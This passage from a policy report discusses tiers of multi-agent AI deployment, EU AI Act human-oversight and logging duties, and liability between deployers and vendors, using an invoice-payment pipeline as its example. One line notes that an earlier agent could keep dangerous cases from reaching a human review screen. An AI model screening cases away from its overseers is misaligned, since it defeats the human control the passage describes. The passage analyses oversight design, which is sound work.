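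An organisation may move to another tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with people gains an outside agent when a customer or supplier starts using one. The invoice company's mailbox might receive polite questions about a late payment that seem to come from a supplier's employee but actually come from an agent that sends 400 messages a day. Buying an agent from a vendor doesn't by itself move the company to another tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The vendor may still hold logs that the company can't see.

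The tiers help identify who can apply which control. The report does not measure how often failures occur in each tier. The firms consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, even internally, so much of what the report predicts for the upper tiers has had little chance to happen in business.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment or for assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

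Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A company that builds a high-risk pipeline for its own use is both provider and deployer.

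These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so the invoice company's pipeline would probably stay outside these duties even then. If the company used the same agents to decide which individuals may buy on credit, the duties would apply. Article 26 would then require the clerk at the end of the queue to have the time to examine 108 cases a day and the authority to stop a payment. The Act has no separate rules for pipelines of agents. Even if a provider designed a good review screen, an earlier agent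 could keep the dangerous cases from reaching it.

### Should the deployer answer for everything?

The simplest approach is to hold the organisation running the pipeline responsible for all of it. The invoice company chose the agents, set the threshold and gave one of them access to the bank, and it can stop them. For this reason, Reid and colleagues assign every control to the deploying organisation in a system under singular governance. A supplier who has lost money can identify the company, but would have little chance of finding out whether the fault lay in the analyst's model, the software around it or the risk agent's instructions.

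The objection is that the company may lack the information it needs to prevent the failure. The vendor of the analyst agent knows when it is about to replace the underlying model, which could invalidate the company's referral threshold. It also knows whether its product uses the same base model as another vendor's risk agent. It may hold the only full logs, since deployers are required under Article 26 to keep only the logs they control. Making the company pay for everything would give the vendor little direct reason to share this information.

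The incentive problem can be large. Suppose a vendor supplies 200 companies, and an unannounced change costs each of them one overpayment of €3,780, or €756,000 in total. Suppose also that warning them and letting them test the new version first would cost the vendor €20,000. The warning is clearly worthwhile overall, but the vendor saves that money by staying silent, while its customers bear the loss.

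Vendors should share the cost, as the objection suggests, but the injured supplier should not have to work out whom to claim from. The company can compensate the supplier first and then recover money from the vendor under their contract. That contract should require notice of model changes, disclosure of the base model, access to logs and quick reporting of known faults. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act will require suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, with an exception for many free and open-source components. This requirement is unlikely to help the invoice company, so if its vendor refuses to announce model changes, the company should either buy from someone else or keep the payment agent's limits low enough that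 it can absorb the loss from an undetected fault.
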